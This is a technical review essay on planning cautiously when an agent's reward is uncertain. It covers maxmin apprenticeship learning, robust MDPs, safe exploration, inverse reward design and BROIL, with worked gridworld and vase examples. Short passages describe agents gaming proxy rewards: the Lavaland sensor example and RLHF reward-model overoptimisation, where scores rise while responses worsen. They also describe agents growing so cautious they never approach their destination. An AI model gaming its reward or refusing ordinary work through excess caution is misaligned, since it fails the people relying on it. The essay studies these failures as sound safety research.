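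In another version, the agent moved in a random direction 10% of the time, whatever action it chose. The maxmin agent then avoided the fifth terrain and even the squares next to it. It still ended up on the terrain occasionally, but much less often than the baseline.

The agent does what the designers intended, but the experiment is not a hard test. Half the time, the baseline draws a reward below −0.5 for the fifth terrain and treats it as the worst on the map. The other half of the time, it treats the unknown terrain as no worse than one it already knows, so we would expect it to cross sometimes. A more demanding baseline would fix the fifth terrain's reward at −1 and plan as usual. That agent would presumably avoid the terrain just as reliably, without solving a game. The adversary is only needed where the worst reward depends on the policy, which could happen among the four familiar terrains.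 In one small example, the maxmin policy randomises between two paths, but Huang and colleagues don't measure what the agent gains by this.

They also kept only maps on which the agent could reach the target under every reward in W. Some selection of this kind is reasonable, since an agent that can't reach the target demonstrates nothing. But it removes the maps where caution might have made the agent give up on its task. The results measure the benefit of maxmin by how the agent divided its steps among the terrains. They don't show how much longer its routes were or how much reward it lost by avoiding a terrain that might have been harmless.

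Two details of the setup make the results harder to interpret. The final policy is the average of the last 2,500 policies, whereas the theorem covers the average of all 5,000. Dropping the first half is sensible because the early rounds are noisy, but the guarantee no longer applies directly. The theory also keeps all weights between −1 and 1, which can't be literally true in an experiment with a target worth 10. The paper doesn't specify the lowest weight the adversary could give the fifth terrain, and this limit determines how long a detour the agent will accept.

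### Fifty-five minutes on a desktop

For a 50-by-50 map with 25 features, the algorithm appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took 3,324 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, averaged over 20 trials, or about ten seconds per round. At that speed, 5,000 rounds would take about 14 hours.

These times come from a version in which Huang and colleagues replaced the ellipsoid method with a cutting-plane method. The theorem's bound on the number of calls to the oracle for W in each round grows with the square of the number of states. For five features, 2,500 squares and four moves, the bound is more than 2.5 billion, before any constant factor. The cutting-plane method also narrows down the region with one wall after another, but it tests a point well away from all the walls so far. Its running time seemed to grow roughly with the square of the number of features, so five features should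 take a small fraction of the time that 25 do.

The description "appeared to converge" is a judgement from watching the algorithm run. With 25 features, the theorem's error bound after 325 rounds is 448 (last row of the table).

For a map of this size, a designer who knows the transition probabilities probably wouldn't need either algorithm. By linear programming duality, the requirement that no policy beats the expert by more than ε is equivalent to about one linear inequality for each state and action on the expert's map, so the whole maxmin problem becomes a single linear program. With a 10-by-10 map for the expert and a 50-by-50 map for the agent, this program would have about 10,400 unknowns. In 2003, CPLEX took about a minute to solve a sensor game with nearly four times as many. The oracles become useful when the planner is a black box, such as an algorithm that learns by trial and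 error without explicitly representing the transition probabilities.

### A cart between two unknown zones

The second experiment uses a planner like this in CartPole, a standard reinforcement learning task. The agent pushes a cart left or right along a track to keep a pole balanced on it, and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. Huang and colleagues marked two zones on the track, a blue one just left of the centre and a yellow one further to the right, with a gap between them. The agent didn't know the reward for being in either zone.

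The learner had two experts to learn from, both trained policies. Expert A balanced the pole on a track with only the blue zone, where each step in the zone reduced the score by 2. It scored above 450 in episodes of about 500 steps, so it spent at most about 25 steps in the zone. Expert B worked on a track with only the yellow zone, where each step in the zone added an extra 2. It scored above 1,000, so it spent at least half its time in the zone.

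Given only expert A's behaviour, the maxmin agent kept the cart in a narrow range slightly right of the centre, between the zones. Given behaviour from both experts, it let the cart move over a wider range that extended further right, into the yellow zone.

Huang and colleagues attribute the narrow range to the agent seeing expert A avoid the blue zone and knowing nothing about the yellow one. But expert A's caution only puts an upper limit on the blue zone's weight, so it should hardly matter, as with the grass in the gardens. An agent with no expert should also avoid both zones, and testing one would have shown whether expert A contributed anything.

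Expert B's long stays in the yellow zone are evidence that the zone is not harmful, since they would otherwise have been a serious mistake. But they would not be a mistake if the zone were worth nothing, so the adversary can still set the zone's weight to about zero. The agent therefore learns that yellow is safe but has no reason to seek it out, and misses most of the extra reward that expert B collected.

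The CartPole results show that the algorithm can work with a planner that has no accuracy guarantee, in this case Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. They provide less evidence about how reliably it works, because the ranges come from 2,000 test episodes, apparently with only one trained policy for each set of experts. Part of the difference between the two ranges could therefore be due to chance in training.

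### The missing comparison

Neither experiment includes an apprenticeship-learning agent. Huang and colleagues explain that, as far as they know, apprenticeship learning requires the expert and the agent to work in the same environment. To use it on the 50-by-50 map, someone would have to assign a reward to the fifth terrain, and a wrong guess is the problem maxmin is supposed to solve.

This is a good reason not to copy the expert's feature expectations onto a new map, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. Both methods could have run on a map with only the four familiar terrains, where the maxmin agent should sometimes depart from the expert's behaviour, as it does in the two-route example. Syed and Schapire's pure maxmin agent, which needs no expert, could also have run on the larger map. Comparing it with the 2018 agent would have shown how much the expert's behaviour adds. A reviewer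 of Huang and colleagues' paper asked for an experimental comparison with Syed and Schapire's method, or at least some intuition about what is wrong with it, and also mentioned the linear-programming version of apprenticeship learning, which doesn't need repeated oracle calls.

The same reviewer doubted that the method would scale to problems with many dimensions, because it calls the planner and the oracle repeatedly. Another asked for harder tasks, and suspected that the restrictive assumptions were made largely to allow the use of results from optimisation. Both complaints seem fair. The assumption that rewards are linear in known features makes the game bilinear and W convex, and none of the proofs hold without it. The largest gridworld in the paper has 2,500 states and 25 features.

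A fourth reviewer liked that the paper included experiments, but said they were "impossible to replicate" without details such as how many experts there were, how many demonstrations they gave, and how close to optimal they were. The published paper gives some of this information. There was one expert in the gridworld, ε was 0.5, and the number of demonstrations followed Syed and Schapire's analysis, although the paper doesn't state the number.

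The experiments give only limited support to the paper's conclusion that the method can learn robust policies from imperfect expert data. In an earlier workshop version, Huang and colleagues describe the gridworld expert as optimal on its own map, and the published supplement confirms that they computed it that way. This expert made no mistakes, so the tolerance of 0.5 made W larger than it needed to be. CartPole is the only test with imperfect experts, and it doesn't vary how imperfect they are.

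Huang and colleagues also acknowledge two limitations in the workshop version that they leave out of the published discussion. They say that extending the method to rewards that aren't linear in the features is an open question, and that the model assumes some reward function is consistent with all the experts, which may be false when experts contradict each other. Neither experiment includes experts who disagree about the same zone or terrain.

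## How the goal differs from robust control and safe exploration

Two of the four reviewers of Huang and colleagues' 2018 paper objected to the word "safe". They wrote that in reinforcement learning the word usually refers to safe exploration, where an agent avoids dangerous states while learning. One described the AI-safety sense as "largely a non-technical or popular press use of the term" and suggested "robustness to misaligned goals" instead. The other thought the paper had more to do with robust policies than with safe learning.

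Huang and colleagues kept "safe policies" in the published paper's title and explain in a footnote that they mean safety in the sense of AI safety, where a policy is safe because it is robust to misspecified rewards and the resulting side effects. The footnote was probably a reply to the first reviewer, since its wording is close to the reviewer's. The remark about the popular press seems unfair, because Amodei and colleagues had listed side effects and safe exploration as separate technical problems in 2016. But "robustness to misaligned goals" describes the paper more exactly than its title. "Robust" alone would have caused a similar confusion, because control engineers already used the word for something else.

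### A trusted reward in an uncertain world

Robust control protects a machine against errors in the model of its surroundings. An engineer who wants to keep a pendulum upright knows her goal, but she may not know exactly how heavy the pendulum is or what will bump into it. One branch, H∞ control, tries to limit the largest possible ratio of the energy of the system's output, such as its wobbling, to the energy of the disturbance. Huang and colleagues cite 2005 work by Morimoto and Doya in which a learning agent faces the worst disturbance from its environment.

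*Taming the Adversary* (Lee and Lee, 2026) trains a controller to balance a simulated pendulum while an adversary learns to push it. The cost function stays fixed. An unrestricted adversary can keep raising the cost by pushing harder, which makes training unstable, so Lee and Lee score the adversary on the ratio of the cost to the squared force it used. On a double pendulum, their controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force level, including one outside the range allowed in training. It also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of masses, although the masses never varied in training. The advantage was smaller on a single pendulum, and Lee and Lee stress that their method has no formal H∞ guarantee.

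The 2018 CartPole experiment used a similar machine, but the rewards for two zones of the track were unknown to the agent. No unexpected forces pushed the cart.

Robust Markov decision processes apply the same idea to transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* dates the first paper on them to 1973. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the problem that planners have to estimate these probabilities from data, and that the best policy is often very sensitive to errors in the estimates. In their model the costs are known and "nature" picks the transition probabilities. For each state and action, nature may pick any distribution that makes the recorded transitions likely enough. The planner works backwards from the last step:

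$$v_t(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c_t(s,a) + \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

Here v_t(s) is the worst-case cost from step t onwards, c_t(s, a) is the known cost of an action, and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of distributions over which the maximum is taken. Ordinary planning uses the same formula with a single known p in place of the maximum. A simple search finds the worst p, which increases the computation by a factor of only about log(N/ε) for N steps and accuracy ε.

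The planner takes the cost function c as given. If the designer forgot to include flowers in the cost, the method finds a policy that tramples them under all plausible transition probabilities.

### Staying safe while learning

An agent that learns by trial and error may not know what an action does until it tries it, and it can't undo every action. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes the aim of safe reinforcement learning as avoiding irrecoverable mistakes during training. Designers usually state the danger in advance as a constraint:

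$$\max_{\pi}\ V_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le d$$

V_r is the policy's value under the reward, V_c is its expected total of some measured harm, such as collisions, and d is the permitted amount. The problem is easy when the transition probabilities are known, because V_c is linear in the occupancy measure and the constraint adds just one inequality to the linear program for the best policy. The difficulty is staying within the limit during training, when the agent has only rough estimates of those probabilities.

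Safe reinforcement learning protects only against harms that the designer thought to measure. Turner points out that a safe reinforcement learning agent can still converge to an arbitrarily undesirable policy if its objective is misspecified. He doesn't want to assume that designers can list all the relevant constraints or specify a reasonable set of possible rewards for robust optimisation. The second point is also an objection to maxmin.

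| | Robust control | Safe exploration | Maxmin over rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is uncertain | Transition probabilities or outside forces | What untried actions will do | The reward |
| What the designer trusts | The reward | The constraint | The transition probabilities and the list of features |
| What the adversary controls | The uncertain dynamics | Nothing (there is usually no adversary) | The reward |
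| When the harm occurs | In use, when the world differs from the model | During training | In use, when the agent pursues the wrong reward |
| What counts as success | A high return under the worst dynamics | Learning the task within the permitted harm | A high return under the worst consistent reward |

### One vase and three successes

A robot has to cross this room from the start to the goal:

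| Left | Middle | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | vase | goal |
| floor | waxed floor | floor |
| floor | floor | floor |

The proxy reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. Going straight across takes two moves and is worth 0.81, but it breaks the vase, an outcome the owner would value at −1. The middle row takes four moves and is worth 0.656, and the bottom row takes six and is worth 0.531.

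Suppose first that the designer uses robust control because she doesn't know how slippery the wax is. The straight route never touches the wax, so it guarantees 0.81. No other route can guarantee as much, so the robot takes the straight route and breaks the vase.

Now suppose she uses safe exploration. A door in the bottom right corner opens onto a staircase, and the constraint forbids the robot from going through the door, even during training. The robot learns the task by trial and error, never falls down the stairs, and settles on the straight route, where it breaks the vase without violating the constraint.

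A maxmin planner given only that the vase's weight lies between −1 and 1 does better. The straight route could be worth as little as 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.09, so the robot takes the middle row, which is worth 0.656 under every candidate reward. But suppose the planner's model gives the waxed square normal grip, when in fact the robot slides sideways into the vase one time in five as it leaves the wax. The middle row is still the correct maxmin policy for the modeled floor, but it is worth only 0.656 − 0.2 × 0.729 = 0.510 to the owner. The bottom row would have been worth 0.531 to her and kept the robot away from the vase.

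The guarantee covers only the finished policy, so the robot could also break the vase before it has a maxmin policy. The robot can move in two directions from the start square, and one leads into the vase. If it starts by moving at random, it hits the vase on its first move half the time.

The perturbed-leader algorithm can make this worse. Because of the noise in its early rounds, the planner often has to find the best policy for a reward function that rewards the robot for breaking the vase. This is harmless if the planner works out these policies on a map, but Huang and colleagues also allow planners that learn from experience, and in a real room such a planner would train the robot to break vases.

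Training in simulation, as in the CartPole experiment, avoids real damage during training. But the policy then depends on how accurately the simulator models the physics, and Lee and Lee note that policies trained in simulation often do worse on real machines. A designer who uses simulation to protect the vase during training may therefore put it at risk later, if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

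### Why an uncertain reward is easier to plan for

It would be natural to protect the robot against a wrong reward and a wrong model of the floor at the same time. The mathematics of the two problems is quite different, however. For a fixed policy π, the value is

$$V = p_0^{\top}\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}\, r_\pi$$

where p₀ contains the probabilities of the starting states, P_π contains the transition probabilities under the policy, r_π contains the expected reward in each state and I is the identity matrix. The value is linear in the reward, but the transition probabilities sit inside a matrix inverse.

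Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a charging station, and after each step it stays with probability q and otherwise leaves for good. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9q). If the reward doubles, so does the value, and tossing a coin between two rewards gives the same expected value as using their average. This doesn't hold for q. The value is 1 when q = 0 and 10 when q = 1, so tossing a coin once at the start to choose between them gives an expected value of 5.5, while q = ½ gives only 1.82.

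*Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) compares the effect of uncertain transitions to a butterfly effect. A small change in one state's transitions can alter how often the agent visits distant states, while a change in one state's reward does not change those visit frequencies.

Because of this linearity, a maxmin planner needs only mild assumptions about the reward set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that a version of the minimax theorem holds for any reward set that is convex, closed and bounded. The rewards in different states can depend on one another in any way that keeps the set convex. There is also an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

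This remains true even if the agent can see its rewards as it goes. Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps. One button always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it can't see its rewards, it can guarantee at most an average total of 5. If it can, it can try a button at random and then stick with the good one, for an average total of 0.5 + 9 = 9.5. But a convex set that contains both possible reward functions also contains their average, under which both buttons give ½ and every policy gets 5. Huang and colleagues' reward sets are convex, so exploring to find out the reward can't raise a maxmin agent's guarantee, though it may well get the agent more under the true reward.

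Uncertain transitions are much harder to handle. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the general problem is strongly NP-hard. According to Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, finding the worst case for a single policy can be just as hard. The best policy may also have to depend on the past, presumably because the transitions an agent has seen provide information about later ones.

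The usual solution is to assume rectangularity, a term from Iyengar (2005). A set of transition probabilities is rectangular if fixing the probabilities in one state doesn't restrict the possible probabilities in the others. In the stricter version, fixing them for one action also doesn't restrict those for other actions in the same state.

Suppose the robot has to cross two bridges, and the wind blows from one side all day. An east wind makes the first bridge slippery, and a west wind the second. Only one bridge is slippery on any given day, but a rectangular set that includes both cases must also include days when both bridges are slippery. The advantage of a rectangular set is that the planner can find the worst case in each state separately, as in Nilim and El Ghaoui's formula. Grand-Clément and Si show that, in general, this kind of step-by-step planning works only for rectangular sets.

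Nilim and El Ghaoui's formula also lets nature choose new transition probabilities at every step. They would have preferred nature to choose only once, but wrote that this version "seems to be hard to solve" when the number of steps is finite. With discounted costs, however, the difference between the two versions shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows.

### A separate reward for every state

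Rewards can be rectangular too, in which case the game hardly needs an adversary. With x(s, a) for the occupancy measure, the policy's value is

$$\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a), \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0$$

If the adversary can choose each r(s, a) separately, it picks the lowest value allowed, whatever the policy is. An ordinary planner can then find the maxmin policy by using these lowest rewards.

However, letting an adversary choose the harm square by square is more pessimistic than the original problem. Suppose the agent knows that a path of ten squares contains at most 1 unit of hidden harm in total. Ignoring discounting, a single reward function can then lower the agent's return by at most 1, but this adversary can put a full unit of harm on every square and lower the return by 10.

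The agent also loses the chance to hedge. In an example adapted from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and acts once. Its rewards depend on an unknown number t between 0 and 1. In the first room it earns 1 − t, and in the second it can either take 0 or gamble and earn 2t − 1. Raising t therefore lowers the reward in the first room but raises the payoff from gambling. If the robot gambles half the time in the second room, the two effects cancel and its average reward is ¼ whatever t is. But if an adversary can choose a different t for each room, gambling only lowers the worst-case reward, so the robot never gambles and can guarantee only 0.

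The hedge improves the worst case only when the reward is averaged over both rooms. A robot that already knows it is in the second room would have a better worst case if it took the 0. Without rectangularity, the best policy can depend on where the robot might have started, which is awkward for a designer who wants to restart the robot halfway through a task.

Gadot and colleagues show that a planner can become too pessimistic by accident. If someone applies the usual step-by-step recursion to a reward set that isn't rectangular, it gives the correct answer for the smallest rectangular set containing the original, which can be much larger when there are many states. They warn that a self-driving car trained with rectangular reward uncertainty could be too cautious to approach its destination.

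Huang and colleagues say that robust Markov decision processes produce very pessimistic policies because they plan for the worst transitions. But much of that pessimism seems to come from rectangularity, the assumption that the worst transitions can be chosen independently for each state. Huang and colleagues make a similar criticism of inverse reward design, an earlier method that they say plans for the worst reward separately at each step or along each trajectory.

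A designer may want to protect the vase from both a wrong reward and a slippery floor. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows how to plan for both kinds of uncertainty, but its method requires both the rewards and the transitions to be rectangular. Even then, the problem can be NP-hard for a single policy if the reward for an action depends on the next state. Rewards that depend only on the current state, like those in the 2018 paper, avoid this source of NP-hardness.

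In the vase room, the rectangular assumption does no harm, because only one square has an unknown reward. A planner that allows for a vase weight of −1 and a one-in-five chance of sliding sends the robot along the bottom row. The assumption can make the planner too pessimistic when an expert's behaviour links the weights of several terrains. Each square then gets the lowest reward that any weights consistent with that behaviour could give it, even if no single set of weights could make all the squares that bad at once.

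## 2017–2026: Caution over a sample of possible rewards

In Huang and colleagues' method, a reward is either in the consistent set or out of it. In the first garden, a grass weight of −0.18 is in and −0.17 is out, and every weight in the set counts equally, however poorly it explains the expert's detour. A planner can instead give each possible reward a probability, draw a sample of rewards from that distribution, and plan cautiously over the sample. The designer then has to decide where the probabilities come from and how much to count the sampled rewards under which a plan does worst.

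### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, get their probabilities from the reward function that the designer wrote. In their example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes the reward function with only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later comes across lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's proxy reward as an observation about what she wants, made in a particular training environment. A competent designer tends to write proxy weights w̃ that lead to behaviour she values in that environment:

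$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^* \cdot \mu(\tilde w)\big)$$

Here w* is the true weights, and μ(w̃) is the feature expectations of an agent that pursues w̃ in the training environment. The number β expresses how good the designer is at her job. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate w:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \mu(\tilde w)\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \mu(w')\big)\,dw'$$

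The prior P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the proxy. Z(w) adds up the same expression over every proxy the designer could have written. Without Z(w), any w that makes all behaviour look valuable would seem likely.

Suppose that in the first garden the designer could write only two proxies, one that sends the agent round the grass and one that sends it across, and she wrote the first. With β = 10, the probability of that choice now falls gradually as the true grass weight rises, instead of dropping at a sharp cutoff. It is 0.998 if the weight is −1, 0.5 at −0.28 (where the routes are equally good), 0.29 at −0.18 and 0.07 at zero.

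No route in that garden touches flowers, so the flower weight drops out of both the numerator and Z(w), and seeing the proxy doesn't change its distribution. A zero for flowers in the proxy is not evidence of indifference to them, because any other number would have produced the same behaviour. The 2018 method leaves the flower weight uncertain for the same reason.

Z(w) is hard to compute because each proxy in it requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a sample of proxies. The other sums over possible paths, which amounts to solving the training map with the proxy and treating the result as if an expert had demonstrated it β times. The 2018 method could presumably also start from a written reward, by using the proxy's behaviour on the training map as the expert's.

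### Planning for the worst sample

An agent that maximises its average value over this distribution ignores the uncertainty, since value is linear in the weights and the average is just the value under the mean weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw weights w₁, w₂ and so on from the distribution and plan a path ξ for the worst of them, in one of two ways:

$$\max_{\xi}\ \min_i \sum_t w_i \cdot \phi(s_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{\xi}\ \sum_t \min_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(s_t)$$

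In the first version, the adversary must use one sample for the whole path, but in the second it can switch samples at every step, as in the rectangular reward sets.

The per-step version is more pessimistic, but it did substantially better in their preliminary tests. They suspect that the limited number of samples explains this. Suppose there are three unfamiliar terrains, each with a weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the agent has 100 samples. The chance that at least one sample puts a given terrain's weight below −0.9 is about 99%, but the chance that at least one sample puts all three weights below −0.9 is about 1%. Whole-path planning will therefore usually underestimate how bad a path across all three could be.

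They also ran into the problem with shifted rewards. Subtracting one action's features from every action's features makes that action worth zero under every sampled reward. The cautious agent then takes that action unless another is better under every sample.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they compared three:

- If the starting state is worth zero under every sample, a very uncertain agent tries to stay where it is.
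- If the average behaviour in the training environment is worth zero, an uncertain agent tries to repeat that behaviour.
- If the agent subtracts a measure of the total reward available across all paths, it prefers paths that compare well with the alternatives under every sample, which is close in spirit to minimax regret.

The training behaviour worked best as the reference, perhaps because the test maps were similar to the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. One reason to trust the training behaviour is that the designer had it in mind when she wrote the reward.

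### Lavaland

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The experiment compared how often the robot entered lava with how often a robot that took the proxy reward literally did.

In the two easier versions, the robot had ready-made terrain features. One version tested side effects with a lava feature that the designer had never considered. The other tested reward hacking with two sensors that gave matching readings for every terrain in training. On the test maps, lava registered as grass on one sensor and as the target on the other. The cautious robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant to reward, so it went to the target that registered on both. In both versions, it entered lava much less than the literal robot did.

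The harder versions had no lava feature. Each square produced 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer's intended rewards were 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When she fitted a reward function directly on the numbers, using 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, the cautious robot avoided lava about as well as before. When she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, both robots did much worse, partly because the classifier was fairly likely to label some lava as target.

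The raw-number result partly answers the worry that caution can't protect against something missing from the feature list. Lava had no feature of its own, but its raw readings, unlike the classifier's output, were unusual enough that the sampled rewards gave it different values.

This caution also makes the robot avoid good things, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect that the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions.

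### Is the sample too pessimistic?

Huang and colleagues consider their method "arguably more robust" than inverse reward design because it doesn't assume a distribution over rewards, as inverse reward design does. They also think that planning for the worst case per step or per trajectory may be too pessimistic. Their method instead applies a single reward function to the whole environment.

The distribution matters less than the first objection suggests, because the planner uses only the worst sample. For flowers, the lower limit of the prior serves the same purpose as the −1 in the 2018 method, and someone has to choose the number in both cases. A more serious problem is that the agent's caution depends on how many samples it draws. If the weight is uniform between −1 and 1, the lowest of 9 samples averages −0.8, and the lowest of 99 averages −0.98. A designer should be able to set a tolerance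 for risk without adjusting the sample size.

The second objection is valid for the per-step version but not for the whole-path version, which also applies one reward function throughout. If each move has only one possible result, choosing a path is the same as choosing a deterministic policy, and the main remaining difference in planning is that Huang and colleagues' agent can randomise. The per-step pessimism also made up for a poor sample. Huang and colleagues' polynomial-time guarantee seems a clearer advantage, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove nothing comparable.

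### The average of the bad cases

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, wanted to let the designer choose how cautious the agent is. A self-driving car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road should slow down or change lanes, but a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can probably carry on. Brown et al. argue that a purely adversarial agent is too conservative for cases like the vacuum cleaner's, and that even in dangerous settings, ignoring average performance can lead to absurd behaviour, such as a car that never merges onto a busy highway.

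Their method, BROIL, needs a probability distribution over rewards. When there are demonstrations, Brown and colleagues use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which gives a reward more probability the better the expert's actions look under it. Each policy then has a range of possible values, some more likely than others. Two measures from finance describe the bad end of this range:

- The value at risk at level α is the highest value that the policy reaches or exceeds with probability at least α.
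- The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average value in the worst 1 − α share of cases.

Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, provide a good example. A robot can cross a grey region on its way to a goal, with an unknown effect on its reward:

| Reward for the grey region | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
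| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

(The paper's formula subtracts these numbers, but its description of the experiment makes sense only if the robot receives them as rewards.) The average is 5, so crossing looks slightly favourable. At α = 0.95, the value at risk is −40, which does not reflect the −500, while the CVaR is −500. At α = 0.9, the value at risk is 0 and the CVaR is −270. The value at risk ignores rare disasters and is NP-hard to optimise, while CVaR has neither problem.

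BROIL blends CVaR with the average. With V_R(π) for the policy's value under the uncertain reward R, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_R(\pi)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V_R(\pi)\big]$$

At λ = 1 the agent optimizes only for the average, and at λ = 0 only for the bad cases. The designer uses α to set how extreme those cases are.

Suppose the flower weight u in the neighbour's garden is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. The worst 1 − α share of these weights averages −α, so the CVaR of crossing the flowers is 0.71 − 0.9α. The blended score for crossing is 0.71 − 0.9α(1 − λ), and the road scores 0.458. The agent takes the road whenever α(1 − λ) is above 0.28, which at α = 0.95 means λ below about 0.7.

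CVaR equals the lowest average an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of the rewards, if it can multiply each probability by at most 1/(1 − α). At α = 0 it can't change anything. At α = 0.95 it can make a bad reward up to 20 times as likely, and as α approaches 1 it can put all the probability on the worst reward. Each reweighted average is itself a reward function, so the BROIL agent is still playing the maxmin game, but over a smaller set of rewards.

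Probabilities now matter. Suppose u is 0 with probability 99% and −1 with probability 1%. The maxmin agent still takes the road. At α = 0.95 and λ = 0, the adversary can raise the 1% to at most 20%, so the crossing scores 0.53 and the agent tramples the flowers. This may be reasonable if the 1% comes from experience with many gardens. But if nobody has demonstrated anything about flowers, the 1% is the designer's prior, and whether the agent is cautious enough depends on how good her guess is.

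### Old machines and a red short cut

CVaR fits into a linear program over occupancy measures, so BROIL is fast. Brown and colleagues solved a 60-by-60 grid in 119 seconds on a laptop, while the perturbed-leader algorithm took 55 minutes on a 50-by-50 map with 25 features. However, the 119 seconds don't include the time needed to sample the rewards, which requires solving many planning problems when the rewards are inferred from demonstrations.

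Brown and colleagues' first experiment has no expert. A factory can replace a machine's parts at a high price or let the machine age, which is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. They drew 2,000 reward functions and set α at 0.99. At λ = 1, the agent never replaced parts. At λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes in the two middle states. Intermediate values of λ let the agent give up a little average value for a large improvement in the worst cases.

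In the second experiment, one demonstration on a small map visits only white squares, and the agent has to decide whether to take a short cut through red ones. At λ = 0, the agent's route again depends on the reference policy, with the same data and degree of caution. If it uses raw values, it cuts through one red square, because white squares might be penalized too and a shorter path crosses fewer of them. If it measures its lead over the demonstrator, it avoids red completely. Any penalty on white squares then largely cancels out, and entering red squares is the main way to fall behind the demonstrator, who never did.

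Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beat Syed, Bowling and Schapire's linear-programming version of apprenticeship learning. The comparison seems a bit unfair. Apprenticeship learning normally assumes the designer knows the sign of each feature, but they removed this assumption because they wanted to infer the signs. Without it, the method just tries to match the demonstrator's feature expectations, as it does when the designer enters every feature twice. They didn't run the 2018 method.

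### From linear programs to robot arms

BROIL's linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed and colleagues replaced it with a policy gradient, which improves a policy by making actions that worked well more likely:

1. Run the current policy several times.
2. Score the same runs under every sampled reward function.
3. Find the reward functions that make up the worst 1 − α share for this policy.
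4. Adjust the policy, giving those reward functions the weight λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) and all others the weight λ, each multiplied by the reward's probability.

With α = 0.95 and λ = 0.8, the bad cases get a weight of 4.8 and the rest get 0.8. Using more reward functions takes more computation but no extra experience, and experience is usually the bottleneck.

At λ = 0, most of the sampled rewards have no influence on the update, and learning can become unstable. In the grey-region task, the policy trained at λ = 0 did worse than the one trained at λ = 0.2 on both the average and the CVaR. A designer who wants the strongest protection may therefore get more of it by setting λ slightly above 0.

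Javed and colleagues then taught two simulated robots from a few comparisons between demonstrations. One robot had to collect rubbish without entering a grey border. The other, an arm, had to reach a target. None of the arm's demonstrations entered a region of unknown value, which was much like the fifth terrain in the 2018 experiment.

| Method | Rubbish collected | Steps in grey border | Arm: steps in unknown region | Arm: steps at target |
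| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the better demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| Most likely reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| Blend of average and CVaR | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

The cautious robot also collected the most rubbish. The most likely reward gave a little credit for being in the white area, so a robot could do fairly well under it by staying there. Many other rewards that fitted the comparisons penalised being there, so a robot that had to do well under those too needed to pick up rubbish. In an Atari boxing game, the blend scored 23.9 and the next-best method scored 1.7.

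A designer using the method would probably get somewhat worse results than these. Javed and colleagues report the best λ for the rubbish and boxing tasks, 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, but a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't check which λ scores best. One of their baselines, GAIL, is a maxmin method in which an adversary looks for the reward that puts the agent furthest behind the demonstrator. It collected only 2.2 pieces of rubbish, and its arm spent 5.1 steps at the target. But GAIL doesn't use the sampled rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how well an agent would do by planning for the worst of them. Javed and colleagues left out Huang and colleagues' method, saying it is effectively limited to discrete problems because it solves hundreds of planning problems, although the 2018 CartPole experiment had a continuous track.

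### Five reward models instead of one

Language-model developers use a learned proxy reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to score well on the reward model. If training goes on long enough, the responses get worse even as the score keeps rising. A simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-n, is to generate n responses and return the one with the highest score. As n grows, the returned response can also get worse while its score rises.

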